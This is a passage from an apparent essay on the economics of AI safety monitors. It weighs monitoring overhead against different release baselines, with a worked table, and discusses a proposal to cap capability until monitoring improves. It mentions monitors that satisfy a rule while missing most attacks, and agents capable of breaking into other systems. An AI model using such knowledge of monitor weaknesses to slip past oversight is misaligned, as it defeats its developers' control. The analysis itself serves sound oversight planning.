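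Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone. Better monitoring would then allow more capable models. OpenAI already did something similar when it held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run.

The choice of baseline changes the result far more than any of the exchange rates do. Suppose that without a monitor the developer would keep serving an older model with a quarter of the new model's effective compute. With a 20% overhead and *x* = 1, the monitored new model performs like one with 4/1.2, or 3.3, times the older model's effective compute. At 12-fold growth the outcomes are:

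| What the developer would otherwise do | Effective compute, relative to that alternative | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Run the new model without a monitor | 0.83 times | 27 days behind |
| Run the new model with a 5% monitor | 0.88 times | 20 days behind |
| Keep serving the older model | 3.3 times | 177 days ahead |

The overhead would have to reach 300% before users were better off with the older model than with the monitored one. Even with *x* = 2, it would have to reach 100%.

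This argument is easy to abuse because it seems to justify almost any overhead. The middle row of the table guards against that. If a monitor with a 5% overhead would also have made the release acceptable, the release justifies only that 5%, and better detection has to justify the other 15 points. Permission to release must also depend on what the monitor catches. A monitor that satisfies a rule but misses most attacks gives users the newer model early, but it also allows the harm that the rule was meant to prevent.

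The right baseline can differ between parts of one company's traffic. A small model that drafts emails would be sold with or without a monitor, so its overhead is a loss of capability. For an agent that can break into other companies' systems, the realistic alternative to monitoring is to keep it switched off. A company should state the alternative for each kind of use, because a single average overhead hides this difference.
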